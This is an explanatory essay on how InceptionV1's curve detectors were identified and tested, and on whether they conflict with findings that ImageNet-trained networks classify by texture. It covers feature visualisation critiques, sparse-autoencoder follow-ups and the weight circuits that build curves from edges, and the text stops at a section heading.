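# Curve detectors and shape circuits in convolutional networks that classify by texture

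## What do the two bodies of evidence claim, and do they conflict?

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of object, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They named their entry in that year's ImageNet competition, a contest between image classifiers on a large collection of labelled photographs, GoogLeNet in homage to Yann LeCun's older network LeNet-5. People who study the network's inner parts mostly call it InceptionV1, while people who test its answers mostly call it GoogLeNet.

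The two kinds of study seem to have found opposite things. Researchers at OpenAI traced the connections inside GoogLeNet and described units that respond to curved lines in a preferred orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these units "invariant to cosmetic properties such as brightness, texture, and color". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which the surface of a cat in a photograph was replaced with elephant skin and its outline was kept. A network that had labelled the original photograph a tabby cat gave the altered one 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. Those percentages come from ResNet-50, but GoogLeNet was one of the four networks in the main experiment and also favoured texture.

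So the same network design contains contour detectors that ignore texture, yet it tends to classify by texture when contour and texture indicate different animals. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each group claims. To understand those claims, we need to know how such a network gets from pixels to an answer.

### From pixels to a class

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a bank of small filters. A filter is a grid of numbers, its weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the layer below, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight that covers it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position with the same weights. One filter therefore produces a whole map of values, one for each position. A unit (many authors write "neuron") is one such filter together with its map, also known as a channel. Leaving aside the spacing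 between positions, the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}w_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $a_c$ is the map of unit $c$ in the layer below, $w_{k,c}(i,j)$ is the weight at offset $(i,j)$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The maximum with zero, which engineers call a rectified linear activation or ReLU, turns every negative sum into silence. A positive weight means that activity at that spot below excites the unit, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

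InceptionV1 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The image first passes through three ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) and two pooling steps, which keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood and shrink the grid to 28 by 28. Nine blocks follow, which Szegedy and colleagues named Inception modules: 3a and 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side on the same input, adds a pooling path, and stacks all the outputs, so the next module receives information from several scales. Extra 1×1 filters compress the stack before the larger filters, which greatly reduces computation. The number of units grows from 64 in conv2d0 to 480 in 3b and 1,024 in 5b, while the grid shrinks to 7 by 7.

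The receptive field of a unit at one position is the region of the image that can affect it, and this region grows with depth. Based on the filter sizes in the published design, the field is 7 pixels wide in conv2d0 and at most 91 pixels wide in 3b, the layer that holds the best-studied curve detectors. From 4b onwards, the widest fields are larger than the whole image, so in principle the later layers have access to the entire object.

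After 5b the network does something quite simple. It averages each unit's map over the 49 remaining positions, and a linear layer computes the score of each class $m$ as a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages:

$$s_m=d_m+\sum_{k=1}^{1024}v_{m,k}\,\bar a_k,\qquad \bar a_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}a_k(x,y)$$

A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into percentages. The average $\bar a_k$ records how strongly a unit responded across the image, but not where. Information about the object's layout can still survive the averaging, because the weights of a unit in 5b and of the layers below it can make the unit respond only to a particular layout (ears above eyes, say). Whether units in 5b do this depends on the trained weights, which the architecture diagram doesn't show.

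Training sets all the weights only to improve the class scores on labelled photographs, with no instruction to detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues emphasize that curve detectors formed even though the classes are many levels of abstraction away from curves.

However, Geirhos and colleagues may not have tested the same trained copy of the design that the OpenAI researchers traced. Their weights came from the public collection for Caffe, a software package from the Berkeley laboratory BAIR. BAIR credits that copy to Sergio Guadarrama, who trained it "almost exactly as described" by the designers, and its notes list small departures, such as leaving out training pictures with altered lighting. Any difference in weights probably matters little for curve detectors, because the OpenAI researchers have also found them in networks with quite different designs, though they call that evidence anecdotal.

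### Features, circuits and units with several meanings

Most of the vocabulary for the inner parts comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that introduced the OpenAI work. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a weighted combination of the units in one layer, often a single unit. It counts a feature as meaningful if the feature genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person could put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A later unit that takes input from an earlier one is called its client. For example, a circle detector is a client of the curve detectors it is built from.

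Some units are hard to interpret this way. Unit 55 of layer 4e (written 4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property shared by all three and found none. They call units with several unrelated triggers, like this one, polysemantic, and regard them as a major obstacle. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can infer an algorithm from it.

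In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference tutorial from the same year, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. By that estimate, most of the network was still unexplained, especially in its later layers. The curve detectors are among the best-understood units and are many layers away from the class scores.

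### What counts as shape, and what as texture

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region "with spatially stationary statistics", which roughly means that any patch of the region looks like any other, as in fur, elephant skin or gravel. They define an object's silhouette as its outer contour in two dimensions, and its shape as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including inner ones. For example, the edge of a cat's foreleg where it crosses the chest is part of the cat's shape but not its silhouette.

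Man-made objects such as bottles were harder to represent as textures because they have no equivalent of fur. The researchers used photographs of many bottles packed together, on the principle that enough copies of any object form a texture. Such a photograph has the same statistics throughout, unlike a picture of a single bottle, which has a neck in one place and a base in another. The researchers say that a texture in this sense can still contain local shapes.

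The necks and shoulders of the bottles are curves, so a curve detector will respond to them all over the picture. By the definition just given, it is then responding to part of a texture, which complicates any contrast between curve detectors and textures. We therefore need to distinguish local shape, meaning contour fragments and small parts that fit within a small patch, from global shape, the arrangement of contours and parts over the whole object. A curve detector in 3b receives input from at most about two fifths of the image's width, so it detects local shape, which can occur in an intact cat, a scrambled cat or a heap of bottles.

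The older position, which Geirhos and colleagues named the shape hypothesis, is that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects, and recognise an object by the resulting shape. They found this view in a widely read review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), which describes intermediate layers as recognising parts of familiar objects and later layers as detecting objects as combinations of those parts. They also found it in Kriegeskorte (2015), who wrote that the network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". They contrasted it with the texture hypothesis, that these networks rely more on object textures than on global object shapes to recognise objects.

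Under the texture hypothesis, networks rely more on texture than on shape, so shape can still have some influence. The hypothesis doesn't cover local shape. The shape hypothesis combines two claims, that the inner units represent shapes and that the network uses them to classify. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the shape hypothesis with a car built up from wheels and windows, and Olah and colleagues later happened to use the same example to describe what they had observed in the weights. If Olah and colleagues are right, the first claim is true of at least one object in one network. The image of a cat with elephant skin casts doubt on the second claim.

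### What the two camps made of each other

Each group knew of the other line of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier visualisation studies, in which high-level units often seemed to pick out object parts, as support for the hypothesis they then argue against. Olah and colleagues respond in a footnote to *Zoom In*, where they describe a "skeptical parallel literature" and group it by complaint. They say four papers, including the one by Geirhos and colleagues, suggest that networks "primarily or only focus on texture, local structure, or imperceptible patterns". They say a fifth suggests that meaningful features matter less than uninterpretable ones, and a sixth suggests that seemingly interpretable units may have been misread.

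The footnote calls many of the papers highly nuanced but criticises media articles that embraced strong versions of the sceptical view. The Register (2019), for example, wrote that the software "couldn't work with the shape of stuff alone", and Quanta Magazine put the strong version in a title, *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Such articles turned a finding about which cue the network favours when shape and texture conflict into a claim about which cue it can detect at all.

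Olah and colleagues also think people struggle to state their views because they lack words for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". A unit that detects dog fur and a unit that detects dogs will both respond to most photographs of dogs, so they behave in much the same way on ordinary photographs.

In his tutorial, Olah asks whether unit 4b:409, which responds to pictures of dog heads, might really be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a fur texture that occurs only on heads. He uses feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the image step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The resulting image contains a snout, eyes and fur in a global structure, and he concludes that the unit detects something more like a dog head. That seems reasonable as a description of what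 the unit responds to most. But an image built to produce the maximum activation gives little information about intermediate activations, so it doesn't settle how much the unit would respond to head fur with no head. It also doesn't show how the network uses the unit's output.

The debate over texture bias continues. BIFOLD's *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI “Sees” Images* presents work by a team that disputes that the hybrid images measure reliance on texture. Kayyam (2026) holds that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are texture-biased, but describes the literature as "split and unresolved".

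### Existing, available, decisive

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three different claims as one.

1. A feature *exists* in the network: some unit, or combination of units, responds to a certain property of the image, and responds because of that property.
2. Information is *available* at some layer: from the activations there, a further computation could recover the property, for example which object's shape the image shows.
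3. A property is *decisive*: when it points to one class and other evidence points to another, the answer goes with the property.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. Curve detectors may exist in 3b while the later layers fail to preserve the arrangement of the curves, so that the outline of the cat can't be recovered from 5b. Or a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) may be able to recover the outline from 5b, while the network's last layer gives it little weight.

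A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the last gap. Suppose the final layer has two inputs for each animal, a shape feature and a texture feature, each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and computes each animal's score as shape plus three times texture. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores 4 for cat and 0 for elephant. The cat in elephant skin scores 1 for cat and 3 for elephant, so the network answers elephant. The cat-shape feature can be read off in both pictures and raises the cat score in both, but removing it would change neither answer.

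The work on curve detectors concerns whether such units exist. Cammarata and colleagues divide their thesis into four claims: the units respond to curves and not to something that merely accompanies curves, they respond to a wide variety of curves, they have no meaningful second function, and as a family they cover all orientations. All four concern what makes the units respond. Olah and colleagues, writing about circuits more broadly, grant that statements about them are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior", and only hope that larger statements could some day be built from these smaller ones. The cue-conflict experiment tests the network's final classification, so it bears on which cue determines that classification. It doesn't measure any inner unit, although Geirhos and colleagues do slip from describing outputs to describing internals when they write that a standard network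 "learns a texture-based representation".

These findings contradict each other only if the presence of a shape feature in a network means that shape decides the network's answers. The best argument for that premise is that training rewards only correct classification, so units as orderly as the curve detectors presumably help the network classify. But they can help in many ways, including by helping it recognise textures made of curved things. They also only had to be useful on ordinary photographs, where a cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together. A network can therefore learn to use both cues without training ever determining which one decides the answer when they conflict.

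## Do InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves?

Cammarata and colleagues count ten units in layer 3b as curve detectors. Olah and colleagues report that these units prefer curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit's receptive field is at most 91 pixels wide, which leaves room for little more than a quarter of a circle that size, so the stimulus is an arc.

When one of these units fires strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues consider this easy to show, and it doesn't prove much, since a detector of clock faces might pass the same test. They make four stronger claims: the curve itself excites the unit (causality), many kinds of curve excite it (generality), it has no second function (purity), and the units together cover all orientations (family). No single test supports all four claims, and some tests took so much manual work that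 the researchers ran them on only one unit, 3b:379.

### Images made to excite the units

Cammarata and colleagues began by applying feature visualisation to the curve units. This produced curves every time, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. If another kind of stimulus activated 3b:379 about as strongly as a curve, that term should have revealed it.

Everything in an image built to maximize a unit's activation is there because it raised the activation, so the curve in a curve detector's image does cause the unit to fire. This is Cammarata and colleagues' main argument for causality. But, as with the dog-head unit 4b:409, such an image wouldn't reveal a weaker response to something else, such as fish scales. The researchers raise this problem themselves and conclude that there is no substitute for looking at how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

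### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

Across the ImageNet photographs, the input to the unit's ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in about 11% of cases. In the rest, the unit outputs zero. Positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so their frequency falls by the same factor with each equal increase in activation, and strong responses are very rare.

The researchers drew random images from every part of this range, including the negative part that the ReLU hides. The highest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualisation. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves that were too flat, slightly misoriented or otherwise flawed. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, with some from curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees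 off. This gradual decline is good evidence against the neurons abruptly switching to detect something else at lower activations, which feature visualisation could have missed.

It still leaves the clocks. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks, and a single activation value doesn't reveal which part of the clock produced it. To find out, the researchers used attribution, which splits the unit's input into the contributions of the units below. In the notation of the previous section, unit $c$ of layer 3a contributes

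$$A_c(i,j)=w_c(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

at each offset $(i,j)$, and these products plus the constant $b$ add up to the sum before the ReLU. Strictly speaking, they only do so approximately. The curve detectors sit behind a 1×1 filter step with a ReLU of its own, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores it. The researchers then took the absolute values of the contributions, so as to include inhibition, and used feature visualisation to draw an image that would excite the units of 3a in those proportions. The drawings showed curves, which suggests that the arcs in the photographs were responsible.

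For a less technical check, Nick Cammarata hand-labelled over 800 images without seeing the activations. He sampled evenly from successive ranges of activation so that the rare strong responses were well represented, and sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off). The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves concentrated at the top, but he had labelled many images that excited the unit as unrelated. Attributions for these images often revealed faint curves that he had missed, and the researchers suggest that in such cases the unit is a "superhuman curve detector".

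### Why count activation instead of images?

Some of the labelling results seem to count against 3b:379 as a curve detector. When the unit fires, it usually fires weakly, and only a small share of the images that produce these weak responses contain curves. Strong responses are so rare that they are invisible in a chart of raw image counts. Even most curves seem to produce a weak response or none. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors, which can greatly distort the results when one group of images is vastly larger than the other. For the same reason, they decline to give a figure for recall, the share of all curves that the unit detects.

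They prefer to ask how much of the unit's total activation comes from curves. Let $p(a)$ be the probability density of activation $a$, and $q(a)$ the fraction of images at that activation that carry the label "curve" or "imperfect curve". The share of the expected activation that curves supply is then

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da}.$$

For example, suppose a unit fires at 110 positions. Its activation is 1 at the 100 positions without a curve and 15 at the 10 positions with one. Curves account for only 9% of the firings but 60% of the total activation (150 of 250).

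By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% for 3b:379. The argument for the measure is that a later unit receives the activation multiplied by a weight, so an inactive unit adds nothing and a weakly active one adds little. Cammarata and colleagues call it conservative because some later steps give strong activations even more influence. Max pooling is one such step, and the published design applies it directly after 3b.

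The other 45% is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. They may well be right, but their explanation relies on one labeller, who knew the hypothesis, and on attribution drawings that have their own problems. I think the 55% is good evidence that 3b:379 is mainly a curve detector, but fairly weak evidence that it detects only curves.

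### Turning photographs and drawing curves

The researchers next took photographs that excite one of the curve units, rotated them, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response followed a bell curve around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing the next one started. Rotation doesn't change the object in the photograph or its colours and materials, so a unit that responded to clocks or fur should have kept firing as the picture turned. The test therefore rules out many rival explanations and is the most direct evidence for the family claim. It can't rule out that the units respond to a feature that accompanies curves and has its own orientation, such as shading along a rounded edge.

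Simple line drawings can test whether the units respond to curves, because the drawings contain nothing else. Cammarata and colleagues borrowed this method from visual neuroscience and varied the orientation and curvature of the lines. The best drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on ImageNet, and they matched the feature visualisations in orientation and curvature. In this experiment, the researchers change only the curve and measure the response. That seems a better basis for the claim that curves cause the units to fire than the feature visualisations and attribution drawings they use to support it.

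When the researchers plotted the units' responses against orientation and curvature, the active region formed a triangle. The more tightly an arc curved, the wider the range of orientations over which it excited a unit. This makes geometric sense because a full circle contains curves of every orientation and a straight line contains none. The units also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. Because an edge is a curve of infinite radius, the researchers treat this response as a natural extension of curve detection, not as a second function.

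The units respond somewhat to lines in roughly the right direction, but they respond more to a smooth arc. The researchers used drawn angles to test whether the units' tolerance for edges meant that they would respond to any shape with such lines. An angle excited a unit when either side lined up with the tangent of the unit's preferred curve, and excited it most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps, and each rounder version produced a higher peak response than the one before.

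The evidence on colour, brightness and texture comes from the same methods. The photographs that excite the units vary widely in lighting and colour, and the drawn curves excited them with or without colour and whether or not the shape was filled in. The evidence on texture is less direct, because these variations don't include surfaces such as fur or gravel. The units are also not fully invariant to colour. They respond somewhat more when the two sides of the curve have different colours, although the particular colours matter little.

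### Fragility and combing

Some results fit less well with the picture of a clean curve detector. The triangle of responses to drawn curves has wispy gaps, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature, sometimes one that a person can barely perceive, can move the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units "fragile and non-robust", and they found the same problem as early as the edge filters of conv2d1. They varied only these two properties of the drawings, and they expect worse cases among all the possible changes to an image's 150,528 pixel values.

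This weakens the generality claim. A curve detector that responds to many kinds of curve may still respond much less to one that looks the same to us. Predictions of its activation from a description of the image will therefore sometimes be badly wrong, but this doesn't mean the unit detects something else.

The other oddity, which the researchers call combing, is that the units respond a little more when short lines stand at right angles to the curve, inside or outside it, like the teeth of a comb. Combing appears in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on the Places365 collection to classify scenes instead of objects. There is also a hint of it in biology. A team that ran a similar optimisation on a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex found that a circle with lines sticking out of it was among the stimuli that excited the neuron most.

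Nobody has a settled explanation for combing, the tendency of curve detectors to respond to lines perpendicular to the curve. Curves with perpendicular lines may be common in photographs, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. Combing may also help the network detect fur. Another possibility is that perpendicular lines increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, since curves in the opposite orientation inhibit the units most.

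Finally, the researchers suggest that combing has no use and is a by-product of how the network suppresses repeated patterns. A line detector has to distinguish one strong line from a texture of many parallel lines, and it seems to do this partly through weak inhibition from lines that run alongside. In conv2d1, lines at right angles to an edge inhibit the edge detectors. Excitation from perpendicular lines might then be an easy way to produce inhibition with an upper limit, because silencing an excitatory input can only remove what that input was contributing.

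Whatever its cause, combing weakens the claim that curve detectors are invariant to texture. They respond more strongly to a curve fringed with short lines than to the same curve with a clean edge, and hair along a contour looks similar to such a fringe.

### Can feature visualisations mislead?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest general criticism of these methods. Geirhos was also first author on the texture-bias study. The paper challenges feature visualisation in three ways, the first of which targets InceptionV1.

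They began by building a network for which feature visualisation gives misleading results. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation with 99.49% accuracy on held-out images. If the classifier identified the input as a photograph, the rigged unit passed on the activation of, say, a feather unit, and otherwise that of a donut unit. Visualising the rigged unit therefore produced a donut, although the unit did not respond to donuts in photographs. The researchers did this to the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualisation with no change in accuracy.

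Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary network, an unaltered InceptionV1, has a similar problem. They visualised the class units in its last layer, fed these images back in, and compared the activations at each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and came nearer to the photographs only in the last third. An image optimised for a cat unit therefore activates that unit through a largely different path in the network than a photograph of a cat does.

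They also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose we know a unit only by the images that produce its highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and we want to predict its response to a new image. We could always guess the midpoint, and we would never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, they showed that no cleverer rule $D$ does better in the worst case. There is always some network function $f'$ with the same two extreme images and the same extreme values for which

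$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The rigged networks show what is possible but provide little evidence about what is likely for 3b:379. The comparison of activations covers class units at the end of the network, whereas a visualisation of a unit in 3b passes through far fewer layers. The paper includes no such comparison for curve detectors, so more work is needed to show whether the result applies to them. The theorem does apply, but only when the extreme images are the only evidence. Cammarata and colleagues also had photographs from the whole range of activation, and drawings that showed how the response varied with orientation and curvature.

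Most of their tests are therefore still valid, because the random photographs, blind labels, rotations, drawn curves and drawn angles involve no optimised images. The evidence from the weights, which includes a version of the curve detectors with every weight set by hand, doesn't depend on optimised images either. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends this kind of combination. It advises researchers to use feature visualisation for exploring, not confirming, and always to look at dataset images as well, though it warns that someone with access to a network can manipulate those too.

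The attribution drawings are weaker evidence. Multiplying activations by weights is sound, apart from skipping the ReLU, but the last step uses feature visualisation to turn the result into a picture. Many of the relevant units in 3a are early curve and line detectors, so a picture built to excite them will tend to contain curves, whether or not a person would find one in the photograph. When Cammarata and colleagues tried using the same kind of drawing to trace contours, it added unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges. The drawings are therefore a doubtful reason to relabel images from "unrelated" to "curve". The 55% figure doesn't depend on the drawings, since it uses the labels as Cammarata assigned them.

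It remains uncertain whether weak activations of these units are always responses to curves. Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments don't fully rule out other stimuli that excite the units. They conclude only that any such stimuli must be rare or cause weaker activation.

### Curve features that no single unit represents

The family claim had a weakness from the start. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the ten units' responses around a circle and found two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. They pointed out that 3b also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and partly fill the gaps. But a unit with two preferred orientations is not obviously a curve detector in the same sense, because it could represent two separate curve features.

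Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, investigated this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each vector of activations $x$ as a sum

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the units, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total of the $f_i(x)$, so that only a few patterns are active at a time. For 3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many patterns as there were units, and used only the units with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated.

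Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to drawn curves in several of the orientations that no unit covered. The double-curve unit 3b:359 split mainly into two ordinary curve features and one double-curve feature. To see whether the double-curve feature was real, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew, which suggests that the original autoencoder had not fully separated the two curves. Similarly, 3b:376, a boundary detector that favours fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

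Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents examples without a systematic count. A later appendix corrects one of its assumptions. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of 3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5×5 units, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated. The features in the original paper remain valid, but an autoencoder trained only on those units will miss some others.

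A follow-up paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), tested the family claim more directly. The second network received the activations for an upright image and had to predict those for 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each learned feature therefore recorded how 3b responds as the image turns. Curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree turn, while a line feature did so after 180 degrees, as the geometry requires. The features also clustered into families much like those people had identified by hand. The clustering is weaker evidence than the symmetry, because Gorton measured the similarity of two features at whichever rotation made them most alike, which favours grouping a curve with its rotated copies.

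Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity*, which Cammarata co-authored, that the units and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous structure rather than separate members of a family. They trained a method that groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active. Activations can vary freely within each active block, so a feature has a position as well as a strength. A single block, with up to 16 dimensions available, stayed active for curves in every orientation.

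As a drawn curve turns through an angle $\theta$, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ travels around a closed loop and returns to its starting point after 360 degrees. Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into waves of increasing frequency:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge 1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

The wave with $\omega=1$ accounted for 59% of the variance, $\omega=2$ for 18% and $\omega=3$ for 12%. The $\omega=2$ wave repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve in opposite orientations. This may explain why curve units in conv2d2 and 3a also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues called echoes and no longer found in 3b. On the new account, units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees draw on the $\omega=2$ wave.

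None of this contradicts the rotation test, because if ten units respond in overlapping bell shapes as a curve turns, their joint activation must also trace a closed loop. The disagreement is about what to count as a feature. *Zoom In* treated features as directions, often single units, whereas Fel and colleagues hold that the large number of separate curve features is an artefact of methods that look for directions. Their alternative rests on a model of how activations are composed, which they present as a hypothesis. Still, together with Gorton's results, it makes the number ten look somewhat arbitrary. It also implies that removing those ten units would probably leave some of the network's information about curves in place.

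### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They found them in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, whose designs differ considerably, and in models trained on Places365. If curve detectors form under such different conditions, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The researchers rightly describe this evidence as anecdotal, since units in two networks can respond to the same photographs and still detect different things, like the dog-fur and dog detectors above. To rule this out, someone would have to run tests like those on 3b:379 in each network, then check whether similar weights connect the units to similar neighbours. Olah and colleagues had not done this, and say only that they suspect the pattern is general.

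Independent evidence exists for AlexNet, from neuroscientists who were looking for something slightly different. Many neurons in a macaque's area V4 respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's boundary, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, asked whether AlexNet had developed similar units. They showed it 362 white shapes on a black background, made from 51 outlines in up to eight rotations, which earlier experimenters had shown to monkeys. They then fitted each unit's responses with a model that multiplies two bell curves, one for curvature $c$ and one for angular position $\alpha$:

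$$R(c,\alpha)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2}{2\sigma_\alpha^2}\Big).$$

Many units fitted the model about as well as good V4 neurons do. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model, and none fitted as well as the trained network's best units. Training therefore produced much of the tuning. Shuffling each unit's responses across the shapes almost eliminated the fit, so the model wasn't flexible enough to fit just any set of responses.

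These units differ from the curve detectors in 3b, because the model describes where a curve lies relative to the centre of a whole shape. But the study supports the broader claim that networks trained only to classify objects develop units selective for curvature, and it did not rely on feature visualisation.

Pospisil and colleagues also found that a close fit on drawn shapes does not guarantee what a unit responds to in photographs. One unit in AlexNet's second layer, Conv2-113, matched the curvature model with a correlation of 0.78 and seemed to prefer sharp points at the upper left, but the photographs that excited it most contained lines in a particular orientation. The pattern on a bedspread excited another unit in that layer as much as the edge of an object did. In the third to fifth layers, responses to photographs agreed better with responses to drawings, and the best-fitting units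 often responded to actual object boundaries, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw. Because the two can differ, the labelled and rotated photographs are an important part of the evidence that 3b:379 detects curves.

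## How does the network assemble edges into curves, boundaries and object parts?

Four layers lie between the pixels and the curve detectors of 3b, and the OpenAI researchers studied the weights in each layer to work out how edges become curves. The weights determine how a unit will respond to any image, whereas testing the unit on an image shows only its response to that image. But a weight means little until we know what the earlier unit detects, so the researchers had to start with the first layer.

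### Edges, lines and early curves

Most units in conv2d0 detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge. The edge units are Gabor filters, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes. A Gabor filter fires only for edges in roughly one orientation, at certain offsets, and with the dark side in the right place. These filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so an edge that gives one filter the input $s$ gives its partner $-s$. Leaving out constants, a unit in conv2d1 that adds their outputs with equal weights receives

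$$\max(0,s)+\max(0,-s)=|s|,$$

which doesn't depend on which side of the edge is dark. If the unit also adds other filters of similar orientation, it tolerates small shifts of the edge, because each filter responds at offsets that the others miss. The researchers call such units complex Gabors, since they resemble the "complex cells" that neuroscientists know from the visual cortex.

The filters of conv2d1 cover a single position, but the 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can compare neighbouring positions. A conv2d2 unit detects a line if it has positive weights from edge units of the same orientation at positions in a row. If the orientation turns slightly from one position to the next, the unit detects a tiny curve. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 are line detectors, and they still respond moderately to incomplete lines.

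The same short edges can activate different units depending on where they are placed. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit for small circles and a unit for diverging lines that both combine complex Gabors. The circle unit has positive weights for edges perpendicular to the direction from its centre, like pieces of a rim. The diverging-line unit has positive weights for edges along that direction, like spokes.

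### The weights of a curve detector

Layer 3a combines the lines and tiny curves into early curve detectors, and 3b combines early curves and lines into the full curve detectors. Let $e_\phi(p)$ be the activation, at position $p$, of the early curve unit with orientation $\phi$. A curve detector in 3b with orientation $\theta$ then receives

$$z_\theta(p)=b+\sum_{\phi}\sum_{\delta}W_{\phi\to\theta}(\delta)\,e_\phi(p+\delta)+r(p),$$

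where $\delta$ runs over the 25 offsets of a 5×5 filter and $r(p)$ collects the input from line detectors and a long tail of weaker connections. This is the weighted sum from the first section, sorted by orientation.

The 25 weights from one early curve unit to a later one form a small picture. When the two units have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore gets a large input when there is a short curve tangent to the arc at each point along it. If the early unit's orientation is slightly different, its weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that it matches better. Early curve units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc.

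A toy example with invented numbers shows the effect of the negative weights. Suppose an early curve unit outputs 1 for a short curve in its own orientation and 0.2 for one in the opposite orientation. At each of five positions along the arc, the later unit has a weight of +1 from the matching early unit and −1 from the opposite one. Five matching pieces give it an input of $5\times1-5\times0.2=4$. Five opposite pieces give −4, so the unit outputs 0. Without the negative weights, the inputs would be 5 and 1, and the later unit would respond weakly to opposite curves. This could explain why the weak responses to opposite curves in conv2d2 and 3a have disappeared by 3b.

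The example also shows that the circuit requires a spatial arrangement, but the arrangement can have flaws. Removing one of the five matching pieces lowers the input from 4 to 3.2, so a broken curve still excites the unit.

The weights also explain why curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when the colour differs across the curve. Line detectors receive positive weights from units that detect a colour contrast across the line, in every hue, and negative weights from units that detect a contrast along it. Curve detectors take input from line detectors, so they would inherit this preference.

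### Why the weights rotate

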